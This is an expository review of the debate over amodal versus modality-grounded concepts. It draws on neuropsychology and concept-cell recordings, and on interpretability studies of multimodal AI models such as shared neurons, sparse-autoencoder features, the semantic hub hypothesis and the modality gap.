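Barsalou's summaries also resemble the central hub that other theorists place in the anterior temporal lobes, though he doubts that one region serves as the hub for all concepts. The encyclopedia entry *Grounded Cognition* (Barsalou, 2026) still lists the existence of amodal symbols and the importance of simulation as open disputes.

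### Knowledge that stays where it was learned

Barsalou expects visual symbols to form in visual areas and auditory ones in auditory areas, and creatures with different senses to form different concepts. A system with several modalities could therefore have knowledge in one that it cannot use in another. The results from the newly sighted patients fit this prediction and the amodal account equally well.

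A fairer test needs a system that can already recognise the same thing in both modalities. Suppose a model can identify a rare breed of dog from its name and from a photograph, and then learns from text that the breed is allergic to a common drug. On the grounded view, but not the amodal one, the model can apply this fact to a photograph only if the photograph activates what it learned from text. Asking it to name the breed first might therefore help it apply the fact, much as holding the comb helps a patient with optic aphasia.

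The grounded view allows for some transfer between modalities. People have often seen and heard dogs together, so a bark can remind them what a dog looks like. Transfer should therefore work best for things a system has often encountered in both modalities at once, and worse for things it has encountered in each separately. It may also work in only one direction, and some image-generating models fail to describe what they can draw. Damage to the parts of a model that process images should make it worse at answering written questions about how dogs look, but have less effect on questions about how they sound.

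Multimodal compression makes these predictions less certain. If the compressed summaries can support thought by themselves, a fact stored in one of them could be available to every modality. Barsalou suggests that the summaries might be enough for rough thinking, but leaves open whether full understanding also needs the sensory areas.

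## Hub theories, doubts about the distinction, and what can be tested in a model

In a third view, each concept has both a central part and several sensory ones. In *hub-and-spoke theory*, the spokes are brain areas that each specialise in one kind of information about dogs, such as how they look, how they sound or what people say about them. The hub is a region of the anterior temporal lobes, towards the front of the brain on each side, that connects all the spokes. Lambon Ralph, Jefferies and colleagues review a decade of evidence for the theory in *The neural and computational bases of semantic cognition*, and hold that a concept depends on the hub and the spokes working together.

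Direct links between the spokes would be enough for a bark to remind someone what a dog looks like. The hub is also supposed to group things that belong together even when they look, move and sound different. A penguin swims like a seal and cannot fly, but people expect it to lay eggs because it is a bird. Lambon Ralph and colleagues argue that a network can learn such groupings if every kind of information passes through a common set of units, and that this would be hard with direct links alone. *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown* describes a neural network of this kind that Rogers and colleagues built. It took in one kind of information at a time, such as an elephant's outline, and its central units came to act as a store for all the modalities. This shows that a hub could work this way, but the main evidence that people have one comes from brain disease.

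### Losing knowledge in every modality

People with semantic dementia gradually lose their knowledge of what things are as their anterior temporal lobes waste away. One patient could still remind his wife where to turn on a country drive, but pointed at some sheep and asked her what they were. According to *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, perception, attention and reasoning stay normal or nearly normal until late in the disease. Patients do badly on tests in every modality and with almost every kind of concept except simple numbers. In optic aphasia, by contrast, a patient who cannot name a comb by sight can still name it by touch.

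Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*, asked 19 patients to draw animals and objects after hearing their names. One patient first drew a duck with a beak and two legs, but a year later drew one with four legs. Naming pictures gets worse in a similar way. Another patient, shown an elephant four times over a year and a half, called it an elephant, then a horse twice, and finally just an animal. The input of each task is the output of the other, so the two tasks share little except the knowledge that connects names with pictures. The comparison is informal because the patients did not all draw the same animals, and Anand and colleagues mostly describe the drawings rather than score them.

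Grounded theorists can reply that the anterior temporal lobes only coordinate the sensory areas, which hold the concepts themselves. On this account, damage to the lobes leaves the concepts intact but makes them hard to retrieve. The four-legged duck is some evidence against this. A patient who couldn't retrieve the concept of a duck should have had nothing to draw. The patient instead drew a generic animal, which is what we should expect if the damage had worn down a record of how animals resemble one another.

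Experiments on healthy people suggest that the spokes matter too. Lambon Ralph and colleagues report that briefly disrupting the anterior temporal lobe with magnetic pulses slows people's judgements about all kinds of things. Pulses to a parietal area that codes how people handle objects mainly affect judgements about manufactured objects.

### Cells that respond to a face and a name

Surgeons sometimes put electrodes deep in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start, which also lets researchers record from single cells. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* describes the best-known result, a cell that responded to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 other pictures. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes another cell that responded to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name.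 Neuroscientists call these *concept cells*.

Such cells are a minority even among those that respond to a single picture. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded from 17 patients and found 314 units that responded to exactly one of the pictures tested. (A unit is one cell, or a few cells that the electrode cannot tell apart.) Only 86, or 27 percent, also responded to the matching written name. The share was 43 percent in the amygdala, 32 percent in the hippocampus and 12 percent in the parahippocampal cortex. In the amygdala and hippocampus, these units also became more active when patients tried to recall the person or thing without seeing a picture.

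Some concept cells respond to more than one concept. The Aniston cell also fired to a picture of her co-star Lisa Kudrow, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, and the Winfrey cell fired weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. Concept cells also take about 300 milliseconds to respond, by which time a name may already have reminded the patient of a face. So they could exist in a brain with separate but linked concepts, at the points where the links meet. They also lie in areas important for memory and emotion, outside the part of the temporal lobe where Lambon Ralph and colleagues place the centre of the hub.

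### One hub or several

Researchers still disagree about where the hub is and whether there is only one. *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* reports that patients' ability to name things and understand words correlates with the condition of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. It adds that some theorists do without a hub and suggest that language helps people to generalise. A 2025 study by Cui and colleagues of 33 people with semantic dementia, summarised in Varma's *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026), found that the left anterior temporal lobe mainly supported abstract verbal knowledge, while the left fusiform gyrus supported both verbal and non-verbal knowledge.

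Lambon Ralph and colleagues now describe a graded hub, developing the idea behind Plaut's model of optic aphasia. The centre of the hub responds about equally to every modality, while one edge responds more to pictures and another more to speech. In *A unified model of human semantic knowledge and its disorders*, Chen, Lambon Ralph and Rogers (2017) built a deep network with connections like those they had measured between brain areas. The network reproduced both general losses of knowledge and losses that mainly affect one category, such as animals. A graded hub might explain some of the differences that Cui and colleagues found, but it is also harder to tell apart from several overlapping hubs.

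Brain scans suggest several regions. In Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, 17 people lay in a scanner and thought about 180 concepts, such as "bird" and "table". Each concept appeared as a word in a sentence, as a word among related words (a word cloud) and with a picture. Ryskina and colleagues then scored each small piece of brain by how consistently it responded to the same concepts:

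C = ⅓ [r(sentences, pictures) + r(sentences, word clouds) + r(word clouds, pictures)]

Here r is the correlation between a location's responses to the 180 concepts in two of the formats. Consistent locations clustered in three regions of the left hemisphere, one each in the temporal lobe, the frontal lobe and the visual areas. But every picture appeared beside the concept's written name, so some of the consistency may come from reading the same word each time.

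Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs of scenes on a screen, with similar scenes close together, and to arrange captions of those scenes in the same way in a separate session. The distances between photographs and between captions, each averaged over all participants, had a correlation of 0.78. Between pairs of individuals, the correlation was only 0.16, probably in large part because averaging removes noise and personal differences.

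Both sets of judgements also predicted brain activity in eight other people looking at the photographs, with peak correlations of 0.36 for photographs and 0.35 for captions. The match was in visual areas, so Simkova and colleagues warn against treating it as direct support for amodal concepts. Two separate systems could also produce similar arrangements, because a photograph and its caption show the same scene.

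### What "amodal" means

Part of the difficulty is that nobody has found a definition of "amodal" that works in every case. Defining it as "responding to several senses" would include representations that simply combine sight and sound, and grounded theorists already accept that those exist. Barsalou has described an informal survey in which researchers who used "amodal" turned out to mean "multimodal".

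Another option is to call a representation perceptual if its parts stand for parts of the thing, as they do in a picture. This works for shapes but is hard to apply to smells, which have no obvious parts. It can also conflict with the definition based on the senses. People and many animals have a rough sense of number that works for both dots and tones, so it is amodal by the sense-based definition. But in leading models of this ability, activity grows with the number of items, as mercury in a thermometer rises with temperature, which makes it look perceptual by the parts-based definition.

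A definition based on location would count a representation as modality-specific if it lies in a sensory or motor area. But scientists do not agree on where those areas end, and a representation's location does not reveal its format. They would also need to know whether the activity is part of the concept or only accompanies it, which Mahon and Barsalou disagree about.

Behaviour alone cannot settle the matter either. In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson proved that a theory using one kind of representation can always match the behavioural predictions of a theory using another kind, if the processes that use the representation are changed too. Some philosophers therefore treat modality as a matter of degree, which fits the idea of a graded hub. Mahon has suggested that the two camps may no longer differ. They have moved closer, since Barsalou accepts compressed summaries and Mahon accepts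 that sensory information fills out a concept in use. But these doubts are more about the word "amodal" than the underlying question. It is still a factual question whether damage to one part of a system, whatever that part is called, removes knowledge from every modality.

Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, largely avoids the distinction. He describes a concept as a plug-and-play device that connects general reasoning to the mind's special-purpose systems, such as those for planning movements or navigating. Someone who wonders whether a chair will fit in her car uses her concept of the car to call up its dimensions. She imagines turning the chair, concludes that it fits, and uses that conclusion to decide to buy it. The concept she reasons with is a temporary label in working memory, separate from the stored information it gives her access to.

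Shea supports this separation by comparing semantic dementia with semantic aphasia, in which people still have knowledge but struggle to use it. In an example from Lambon Ralph and colleagues, people with either condition may fail to name a picture of a tiger. Hearing the sound "t" does not help those with semantic dementia, but it often helps those with semantic aphasia, who often say "lion" if given the sound "l" instead. Shea's account is compatible with either a single hub or a distributed store. He also raises the possibility that a system has one label for dogs but keeps its information about them in several places.

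### Four tests for a network

Text and images both become vectors in a model's shared layers, so asking whether a representation there is more like a picture or a sentence is less useful than it is for a brain. The question is still somewhat useful because the vectors for image patches carry information about position. Researchers can also record every unit in a network, change any of them and then restore the original, which gives them evidence beyond behaviour. Ryskina and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues have proposed that language models also develop a semantic hub.

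The simplest test is whether the same units respond to a thing in both modalities. A unit can be a single number in a representation or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Suppose a layer has 10,000 units, and researchers pick the 100 that best distinguish photographs of dogs from other photographs and the 100 that best distinguish text about dogs from other text. By chance the two sets would share about one unit (100 × 100 ÷ 10,000), so an overlap of 60 would be far more than chance predicts. The photographs should contain no writing, or the units may be responding to words in both cases. Even a large overlap would not show that the model uses those units.

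A concept may also be spread over many units, so a second test compares directions. Researchers average the representations of texts about dogs and subtract the average for other texts, then do the same with photographs:

d_text = mean(dog texts) − mean(other texts)

d_image = mean(dog photographs) − mean(other photographs)

A cosine similarity near 1 between the two results means that the model encodes the difference between dogs and other things in the same way for text and images. The subtraction matters because it removes a constant modality gap. If every image vector were a text vector plus a constant vector g, g would appear in both image averages and cancel out. A gap of that kind is therefore compatible with a unified concept.

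Similar distances are weaker evidence of shared concepts than similar directions. Rotating a map keeps the distances between towns the same but changes which way is north. Likewise, a model could arrange animals in the same pattern for text and images while using different directions for each. Even separately trained models may come to share such patterns.

A third test is whether an intervention has the same effects in each modality. Researchers can take the direction found from text, scale it to length 1 and remove it from the model's internal state h while the model processes a photograph:

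h′ = h − (h · d)d

If the model uses that direction for dogs in photographs, removing it should make the model worse at recognising them and at drawing conclusions about them. The model should not get much worse at recognising cars, and removing a random direction should do less harm. Some of the questions should have answers that do not include the word "dog". Otherwise the intervention might only stop the model from producing that word, which would affect both modalities even if their concepts were separate.

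Researchers should also run the test before any retraining. In a simulation that Lambon Ralph and colleagues describe, gradual damage to a hub affected all categories about equally. Sudden damage followed by retraining left the network worse at animals than at manufactured objects.

The last test is whether knowledge gained in one modality becomes usable in another, as with the rare breed's drug allergy. After teaching the model the fact in text, researchers can compare how much its answers improve:

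transfer = (gain on photographs) ÷ (gain on text)

If training on text raises accuracy from 20 to 80 percent on text and from 20 to 50 percent on photographs, transfer is 30 ÷ 60, or one half. Researchers should also train on photographs and test on text. If the model answers correctly only after naming the breed, it had stored the fact but did not retrieve it from the photograph alone.

| Test | Unified concept | Linked concepts | Hub and spokes |
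|---|---|---|---|
| Do the same units respond? | Yes, once the model has processed the input far enough | Mostly different units | Same units in the hub, different ones in the spokes |
| Do the same directions encode the concept? | Yes | Different directions, with a learned mapping between them | Same directions in the hub, often different ones in the spokes |
| Does an intervention have the same effects? | Yes | Strongest in the modality altered, with some effect through the link | Yes for the hub, but uneven for a spoke |
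| Does new knowledge transfer? | Yes, if the model recognises the thing in both modalities | Only when the link is active, and perhaps in one direction | Yes if the hub stores it, less reliably if a spoke does |

A unified concept has to play the same role in every modality, so interventions and transfer are better evidence than overlapping units or directions. Transfer alone is not decisive, because a strong link between separate concepts could also transfer a new fact almost perfectly. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to disrupt the suspected link and test whether the model could still apply the fact to photographs.

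The hub view is the hardest to refute, because almost any mixture of shared and separate results fits some division into hub and spokes. For a fair test, researchers need to say in advance which layers they expect to form the hub. They also need to allow for a difference between brains and adapter models. Reading about dogs can activate visual areas of a person's brain, but an adapter model's vision network does not run when the input is only text, so disabling that network cannot change the model's answer to a written question about how dogs look. If the model has a visual spoke that helps it understand text, the spoke must be in the language model's own layers.

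## The case that models hold unified concepts

The evidence for unified concepts comes mainly from two of these tests, those for shared units and for the effects of interventions.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

A *neuron* in an artificial network is a unit that computes a single number from its inputs. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described neurons in CLIP that each respond to one person or theme in many forms. The best known responds to pictures of spiders, pictures of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. OpenAI's summary, *Multimodal neurons*, compares it to a "concept cell" in the human brain that responds to the actress Halle Berry.

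These neurons affect how CLIP classifies images. One responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, and making it fire led CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank. But the words in these experiments were in pictures, so they reached CLIP as pixels. Because the neurons are in CLIP's image network, they show that one network can learn to treat a thing and its printed name alike, but not that CLIP's image and text networks share a concept.

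The search also missed some concepts that CLIP can recognize. CLIP can often identify a photograph as taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspect that CLIP encodes the city as a direction across many neurons, or in some more complicated way.

A stricter test needs text that enters the model as text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied an adapter model that connects BEIT, a vision network that had never processed text, to GPT-J, a language model that had never processed images. Training on captioned photographs adjusted only a linear projection between the two networks. Schwettmann and colleagues compare this setup to Molyneux's question, with the captions giving the newly sighted man a chance to learn.

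The researchers first checked whether the projection turned pictures into words. For each vector it produced, they found the nearest words in GPT-J's vocabulary and scored how well those words fitted the picture. The words scored 19.2, the same as words near random vectors, while the model's own captions scored 23.6. So the vectors are not yet recognisable as words when they enter GPT-J, and its layers must connect them with language.

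To find the neurons responsible, Schwettmann and colleagues gave each one a score for its effect on the main noun in the caption:

g = Z · ∂y/∂Z

Here Z is the neuron's activity and y is the model's score for the noun. The result is high when the neuron is active and the noun's score depends on it. They then worked out which words each high-scoring neuron made more likely. For one neuron that detected horses in photographs, these included "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". About half of the high-scoring neurons had readable lists like this.

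Switching off the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4 percent of those in the relevant parts of GPT-J, cut the probability of the noun by 80 percent on average. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers made little difference.

GPT-J's neurons were trained only on text, so they cannot be visual units that words came to activate, which is how someone who thinks concepts are grounded in perception might explain a shared unit. But the experiment measured only the probability of one word. Switching off the neurons may have stopped the model from outputting "horse" without affecting anything else it could do with the picture.

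### Features learned from text that respond to pictures

Looking at single neurons is not always the best way to find what a model represents. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found that neurons in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet were harder to interpret than the features that a sparse autoencoder found in its middle layer. The autoencoder approximates the model's state x as a sum:

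x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

Each d is the direction of one feature, each f is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active per token.

The autoencoders learned only from the model's activity on text, but many of the features they found also responded to images. One responds to both mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also the most active feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Russian and Vietnamese. Another responds to text about backdoors, which are hidden ways into software, and to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. Captions for such pictures would probably not mention software, so this feature seems to represent something more general than a word, such as secret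 access.

Templeton and colleagues chose these examples and do not report what share of features respond to the same thing in both text and images. Some features responded strongly to almost any image, so to find features for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, the researchers excluded those that were also active for a picture of Taylor Swift. The bridge feature then ranked first, followed by two for San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails.

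A dictionary learned from text is also biased towards shared features. Its directions are useful for describing the model's activity on text, so this method would probably miss a purely visual concept of a bridge if Claude also had one. Templeton and colleagues showed that features affect behaviour: when they held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude started to describe itself as the bridge. But they used written prompts, so this doesn't show that Claude uses the feature when it looks at a photograph.

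Later work found features that respond to drawings made of text. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied Claude models from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5 using ordinary prose, ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters) and SVG code, which describes a drawing as a list of shapes with sizes and positions. One feature responded to prose about eyes in several languages, to the "@" signs used for eyes in an ASCII face, and to the circles used for eyes in SVG code. The researchers had removed any labels that might have revealed what the drawings showed.

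The feature depended on the rest of the drawing. An "@" sign activated it only after enough lines had appeared to suggest a face, and a circle in SVG code activated it only after the circle for the head. When the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the face, the feature no longer activated.

Tarng and colleagues show that a feature can respond to how something is drawn as well as to its name. They call these features cross-modal, but prose, ASCII art and SVG code are all text. The model processes them as tokens without using a vision network, so the result is not evidence about photographs.

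Tarng and colleagues also found that a feature linked to a word can affect a drawing. In Sonnet 4.5, one feature normally makes the model more likely to write "smile". They gave the model the code for a smiley face, asked for a similar drawing and pushed this feature in the negative direction. The model changed the numbers that set the curve of the mouth and produced a frown. A weaker push gave a straight mouth. They present these results as preliminary.

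### A common space in the middle layers

Individual neurons and features could be exceptions in a model that mostly keeps its modalities apart. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, make a broader claim, named after the hub in hub-and-spoke theory. They propose that a model's early layers convert different kinds of input into a common space, its middle layers work in that space, and its last layers convert the result into the required output. If so, a photograph should be closer to its own caption than to an unrelated one:

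sim(photograph, its caption) > sim(photograph, another caption)

Here sim is the cosine similarity between the model's representations at a given layer. Wu and colleagues tested this with 1,000 captioned photographs in two models that process images and text, LLaVA and Chameleon. They also used 1,000 labelled sound clips in SALMONN, an audio-language model, and 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences in several language models. In each case, matching inputs had more similar representations in the middle layers than mismatched ones did. LLaVA and Chameleon, unlike CLIP, were not trained with an objective that directly rewarded this similarity.

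Wu and colleagues then tried to read the middle layers with a tool called the *logit lens*. A language model turns its final state into a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and the logit lens applies the same step to an earlier state h:

p(word) = softmax(O h)

O is the table of output vectors for words, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, its states from about layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, showed the reverse pattern. BLOOM, whose training languages were more balanced, had no clear dominant language in its middle layers, but translations still had similar representations there. A common space therefore doesn't have to be readable as any one language.

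Pictures were harder to read this way. For images of a single colour, the word nearest to a patch in LLaVA's middle layers was the right colour word at most about 20 percent of the time, though this is far above chance for a vocabulary of many thousands of words.

Similar representations could still be a by-product of training that the model never uses, so Wu and colleagues also changed them. They showed Chameleon an image with two colours and replaced the vectors for one colour with a vector made from the word for a third. At the best layers, the model named both the new colour and the untouched one correctly in more than 80 percent of 48 cases. They included the untouched colour to check that the model was not repeating the inserted word for everything.

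A test with sound is harder to explain as the model repeating an inserted word. Wu and colleagues played animal noises to SALMONN and asked whether the animal was a mammal. While the model processed the sound of a mammal, they added the vector for a non-mammal word, such as "duck", and subtracted the vector for the animal's own name. This made the model more likely to answer "no". The inserted word was not the answer, so the model must have used it to classify the animal.

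The effect also held between words and digits. While Llama models completed sums such as "4 = 1 + 3", Wu and colleagues used English number words to change the 3 to a 2. In more than 90 percent of cases at the best setting, the model wrote the 2 and then added "+1" to make the sum correct, so it had used the altered number in its arithmetic.

### Neurons shared by sound and text

Wu and colleagues measured similarity by comparing whole vectors, which can hide what two inputs have in common. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that most numbers in a vector have little to do with any particular label, such as anger. In the three audio-language models they tested, less than 10 percent of the variation in cosine similarity was explained by whether a sound and a description matched.

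They looked instead for the neurons most specific to each label by comparing each neuron's average activity for that label with its average for the others. For "angry", they did this once with recordings of angry voices and once with sentences such as "The speaker feels angry", and took the 100 or 200 highest-scoring neurons from each. They repeated this for 24 labels covering emotions, animal sounds, spoken languages and the speaker's gender. In all three models, matching sounds and descriptions shared more neurons than mismatched ones. The difference was statistically significant for emotions, animals and languages, but there were too few gender labels to test.

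Lin and colleagues then switched off more and more of the shared neurons for each task and recorded how many it took for accuracy to fall by more than a tenth and stay down. The first number in the table is for the task the neurons belong to, and the second is for the other three tasks.

| Task | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sounds | 1,745 / 36,014 | 984 / 123,275 | 5,973 / 5,973 |
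| Emotion | 1,618 / 71,812 | 5,862 / 180,203 | 10,336 / 26,763 |
| Speaker's gender | 1,255 / 264,115 | 74,073 / 251,664 | 317 / 93,948 |
| Spoken language | 3,817 / 107,461 | 19,538 / 102,782 | 5,430 / 5,430 |

In ten of the twelve cases, performance fell first on the task the neurons were associated with, often by a wide margin. The gender result for Audio Flamingo 3 is fragile, since it held in only 39 percent of repeated samples of the data. Switching off the shared neurons reduced performance about as much as switching off those most specific to sound, so the models seem to rely on the shared neurons to process sound.

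Both exceptions are in DeSTA2.5-Audio, which also receives a written transcript of any speech. The transcript can reveal the language without the sound, but it can't explain the result for animal noises, which almost never produce one. DeSTA2.5-Audio's language model was also kept frozen, while those in the other two models were adjusted on sound and text together, but three models are too few to tell whether this matters.

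Lin and colleagues also pushed the shared neurons in directions calculated from text alone. In 42 of 72 cases, this made the models choose the intended label significantly more often than pushing random neurons did. Qwen2.5-Omni normally described 20 percent of silent clips as happy. Pushing the shared neurons toward "happy" raised that to 100 percent, while pushing the most effective of five random sets of neurons raised it to only 45 percent.

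The neurons do not seem to depend on one word. When Lin and colleagues replaced "angry" with synonyms such as "furious", they found largely the same neurons, and switching them off had almost the same effect. But the accuracy tests all used recordings, so they do not show whether the models also need these neurons to understand written descriptions of anger.

### How much of a model is shared

Finding shared neurons does not show how common they are. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) sorted all 352,256 neurons of this type in LLaVA 1.5 by what activated them. They ran the model on 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions and, for each neuron, kept the 50 examples that activated it most. They counted an example as multimodal if the neuron responded strongly to several image patches and several text tokens.

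By this measure, 5.5 percent of neurons were clearly multimodal, meaning that more than 80 percent of their examples qualified. Another 5.4 percent were clearly visual and 14.2 percent clearly textual, while 5.7 percent responded strongly to neither. The remaining neurons, about 69 percent, did not fit clearly into any group. Visual and textual neurons were most common in the early and middle layers, and multimodal ones in the later layers. Xu and colleagues found similar trends in another model, InternVL 2.5.

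The multimodal neurons usually responded to related things in the two modalities. One responded to pictures of doughnuts and to text about doughnuts, and another to pictures of zebras in motion and to words such as "walking" and "running". But each description appeared with its picture, so some neurons may have responded to a word partly because of the picture. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting sounds and descriptions separately.

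Outsiders can study closed frontier models only through their behaviour. *Relative Drawing Identification Complexity is Invariant to Modality in Vision-Language Models* (Freitas, Håvardstun and colleagues, 2025) tested six earlier models this way, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers gradually simplified people's doodles of 20 things, such as a house and a cat. Each model received a doodle either as an image or as code listing the coordinates of its lines. For each thing, the researchers looked for the drawing with the fewest lines that a model could still identify in at least half of 50 attempts.

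The models needed more lines on average to recognise things from coordinates (11.5) than from images (6.7). But things that needed few lines as images also tended to need few as coordinates. The rank correlation between the two orders was 1.00 for Llama and Pixtral, 0.87 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.57 for Gemini, 0.36 for Claude and 0 for GPT-4o.

This is the weakest evidence in the case for unified concepts. The perfect scores come from ranking only three things for Llama and two for Pixtral, because these models recognised so few drawings from coordinates. With two things, the rankings would agree half the time by chance. A house is also easier to draw with a few lines than a cat, so two separate systems could rank them the same way. Freitas and colleagues accept that their method cannot show whether the models share representations internally.

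### Shared concepts, or images translated into words?

A unit could also respond to both a photograph and a word because the model has translated the photograph into words. Suppose a model has separate visual and verbal concepts of a horse, and a learned link activates the verbal one whenever the visual one is active. Units for the verbal concept will then respond to photographs of horses too. Switching them off will damage captions, and changing them will change what the model says about a picture. The linked view therefore predicts many of the same results as the unified view. The same alternative explanation applies to human concept cells.

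Some of the evidence fits translation well. Schwettmann and colleagues describe the neurons they studied as converting images into text. Wu and colleagues found colour words near the representations of coloured patches. Xu and colleagues found most multimodal neurons in the later layers, where a model is close to producing its next word.

The amodal view predicts translation into a common state, so such translation is not evidence against unified concepts. The more important issues are whether the common state represents a concept or only a word, and whether the model uses it for everything it has learned about how the thing looks or sounds.

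There is fairly good evidence that models share more than a word across text, images and sound. The neurons that Lin and colleagues studied still responded when "furious" replaced "angry", and the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages. SALMONN used an inserted animal name to answer a question about mammals, which it could not have done by labelling a sound without connecting the label to information about the animal.

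There is much less evidence that models represent a concept using only the common state. Most of these experiments used things that a short caption can name, such as horses, colours and angry voices. A photograph shows the exact angle of a horse's neck and the pattern of light on its coat, which a caption would usually leave out. If a model keeps such details in states that text never activates, and uses them to recognise or compare horses, part of its concept of a horse is specific to vision. Xu and colleagues found about as many clearly visual neurons in LLaVA as clearly multimodal ones, so such states could exist even inside its language model.

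## The case that models hold separate concepts joined by links

CLIP places the vectors for the word "dog" and a photograph of a dog far apart, though we might expect them to be close together if both led to the same concept. Liang, Zhang and colleagues first described this separation, called the modality gap, in *Mind the Gap* (2022). They found it in CLIP and in models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

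### The modality gap

To measure the gap in CLIP, Liang and colleagues took 5,000 captioned photographs and subtracted the average caption vector from the average image vector:

g = mean(image vectors) − mean(text vectors)

CLIP scales every vector to length 1, so g can be at most 2 long. Its length was 0.82.

A small example shows how a model can have a gap and still match pictures with words. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, one for the modality and one for the animal:

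| Input | Modality | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| The word "dog" | 1 | 0.5 |
| A photograph of a dog | −1 | 0.5 |
| The word "cat" | 1 | −0.5 |
| A photograph of a cat | −1 | −0.5 |

The cosine similarity between the two dogs is negative:

(1 × −1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (√1.25 × √1.25) = −0.75 ÷ 1.25 = −0.6

The word "dog" has a similarity of 0.6 with the word "cat", which is higher than its similarity with the photograph of a dog. But its similarity with the photograph of a cat is −1, so the model still picks the dog when it only has to choose between the two photographs. CLIP's training only compares images with captions, so a gap like this adds little to its training loss.

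Subtracting each modality's average, (1, 0) for text and (−1, 0) for images, turns both dog vectors into (0, 0.5) and raises their similarity from −0.6 to 1. This gap is only a constant offset, so it does not rule out a unified concept of a dog.

The gap also has causes that have little to do with the concepts themselves. Liang and colleagues found that an untrained network squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone. In one image network with random weights, the average similarity between the vectors for two inputs was 0.99. When they randomly set a network's weights 25 times and gave it the same data each time, they got 25 different cones. The outputs of the two networks in a dual encoder therefore start in different places, and would do so even if both networks processed the same kind of data. Liang and colleagues argue that training then preserves the separation.

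Later work disagrees about why training leaves a gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remained after training in a simulation that removed the separate cones and other suspected causes, and attributes the gap to contrastive training, the method CLIP uses. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, proved that a model that fully minimised the contrastive objective would have no gap, even if its vectors stayed in cones. They argue that real models keep a gap because each modality's vectors collapse into a flat slice of the space, and the two slices are at an angle to each other. These results may be compatible, because the proof describes the best possible outcome with unlimited data, which real training may never reach.

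If Yi and colleagues are right, the gap is more than a constant offset, and subtracting averages cannot line up every pair. Experiments by Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* support this. When they moved the average image and text vectors of several models to the same point, the two sets of vectors still had clearly different distributions, and the models became worse at matching images with captions. Researchers have had to look at individual features to find out what else differs.

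### Features that respond to only one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on the final vectors of four models. Three were dual encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2), and the fourth, AIMv2, learned by predicting sequences. For each feature i they calculated a *modality score* from its activity z on images and on text:

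modality score = mean image activity ÷ (mean image activity + mean text activity)

A feature that responds only to images scores 1, one that responds only to text scores 0, and one that responds equally to both scores ½. Most features in all four models scored close to 0 or 1. When Papadimitriou and colleagues weighted the features by how active they were, single-modality features accounted for almost all of the activity.

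This result held across training runs. In five autoencoders trained on SigLIP2, each with 4,096 features, about 512 features accounted for 99 percent of the activity. These active features were nearly the same in every run, with an average similarity of 0.92, but the average for all 4,096 was only 0.16. Changing the training data from five images per text to five texts per image made little difference to the most active features.

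A feature's direction can support a different conclusion from its activity. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested whether each direction could be used to sort image vectors from text vectors. A direction at right angles to everything that distinguishes the modalities should do no better than guessing. Many directions did little better than that, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, although those of the most active features often separated images from text well.

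A feature can respond only to images even though its direction is almost unrelated to whether the input is an image, because a sparse autoencoder keeps only the highest-scoring features for each input and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a feature for dogs scores 0.9 on photographs of dogs and 0.7 on sentences about them, and the cut-off is 0.8. The feature will appear to respond only to photographs, though the underlying vectors contain much the same information in both cases.

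Papadimitriou and colleagues also looked for pairs of features that connect the modalities. Their *bridge score* for an image feature i and a text feature j is:

B(i, j) = mean(zᵢ on the image × zⱼ on its caption) × (dᵢ · dⱼ)

The first part is high when the two features are active on matching images and captions. The second is the cosine similarity of their directions, d. Features that are often active together still score 0 if their directions are at right angles. High-scoring pairs tended to make sense. For example, a visual feature for surfboards was connected to a cluster of text features for related descriptions.

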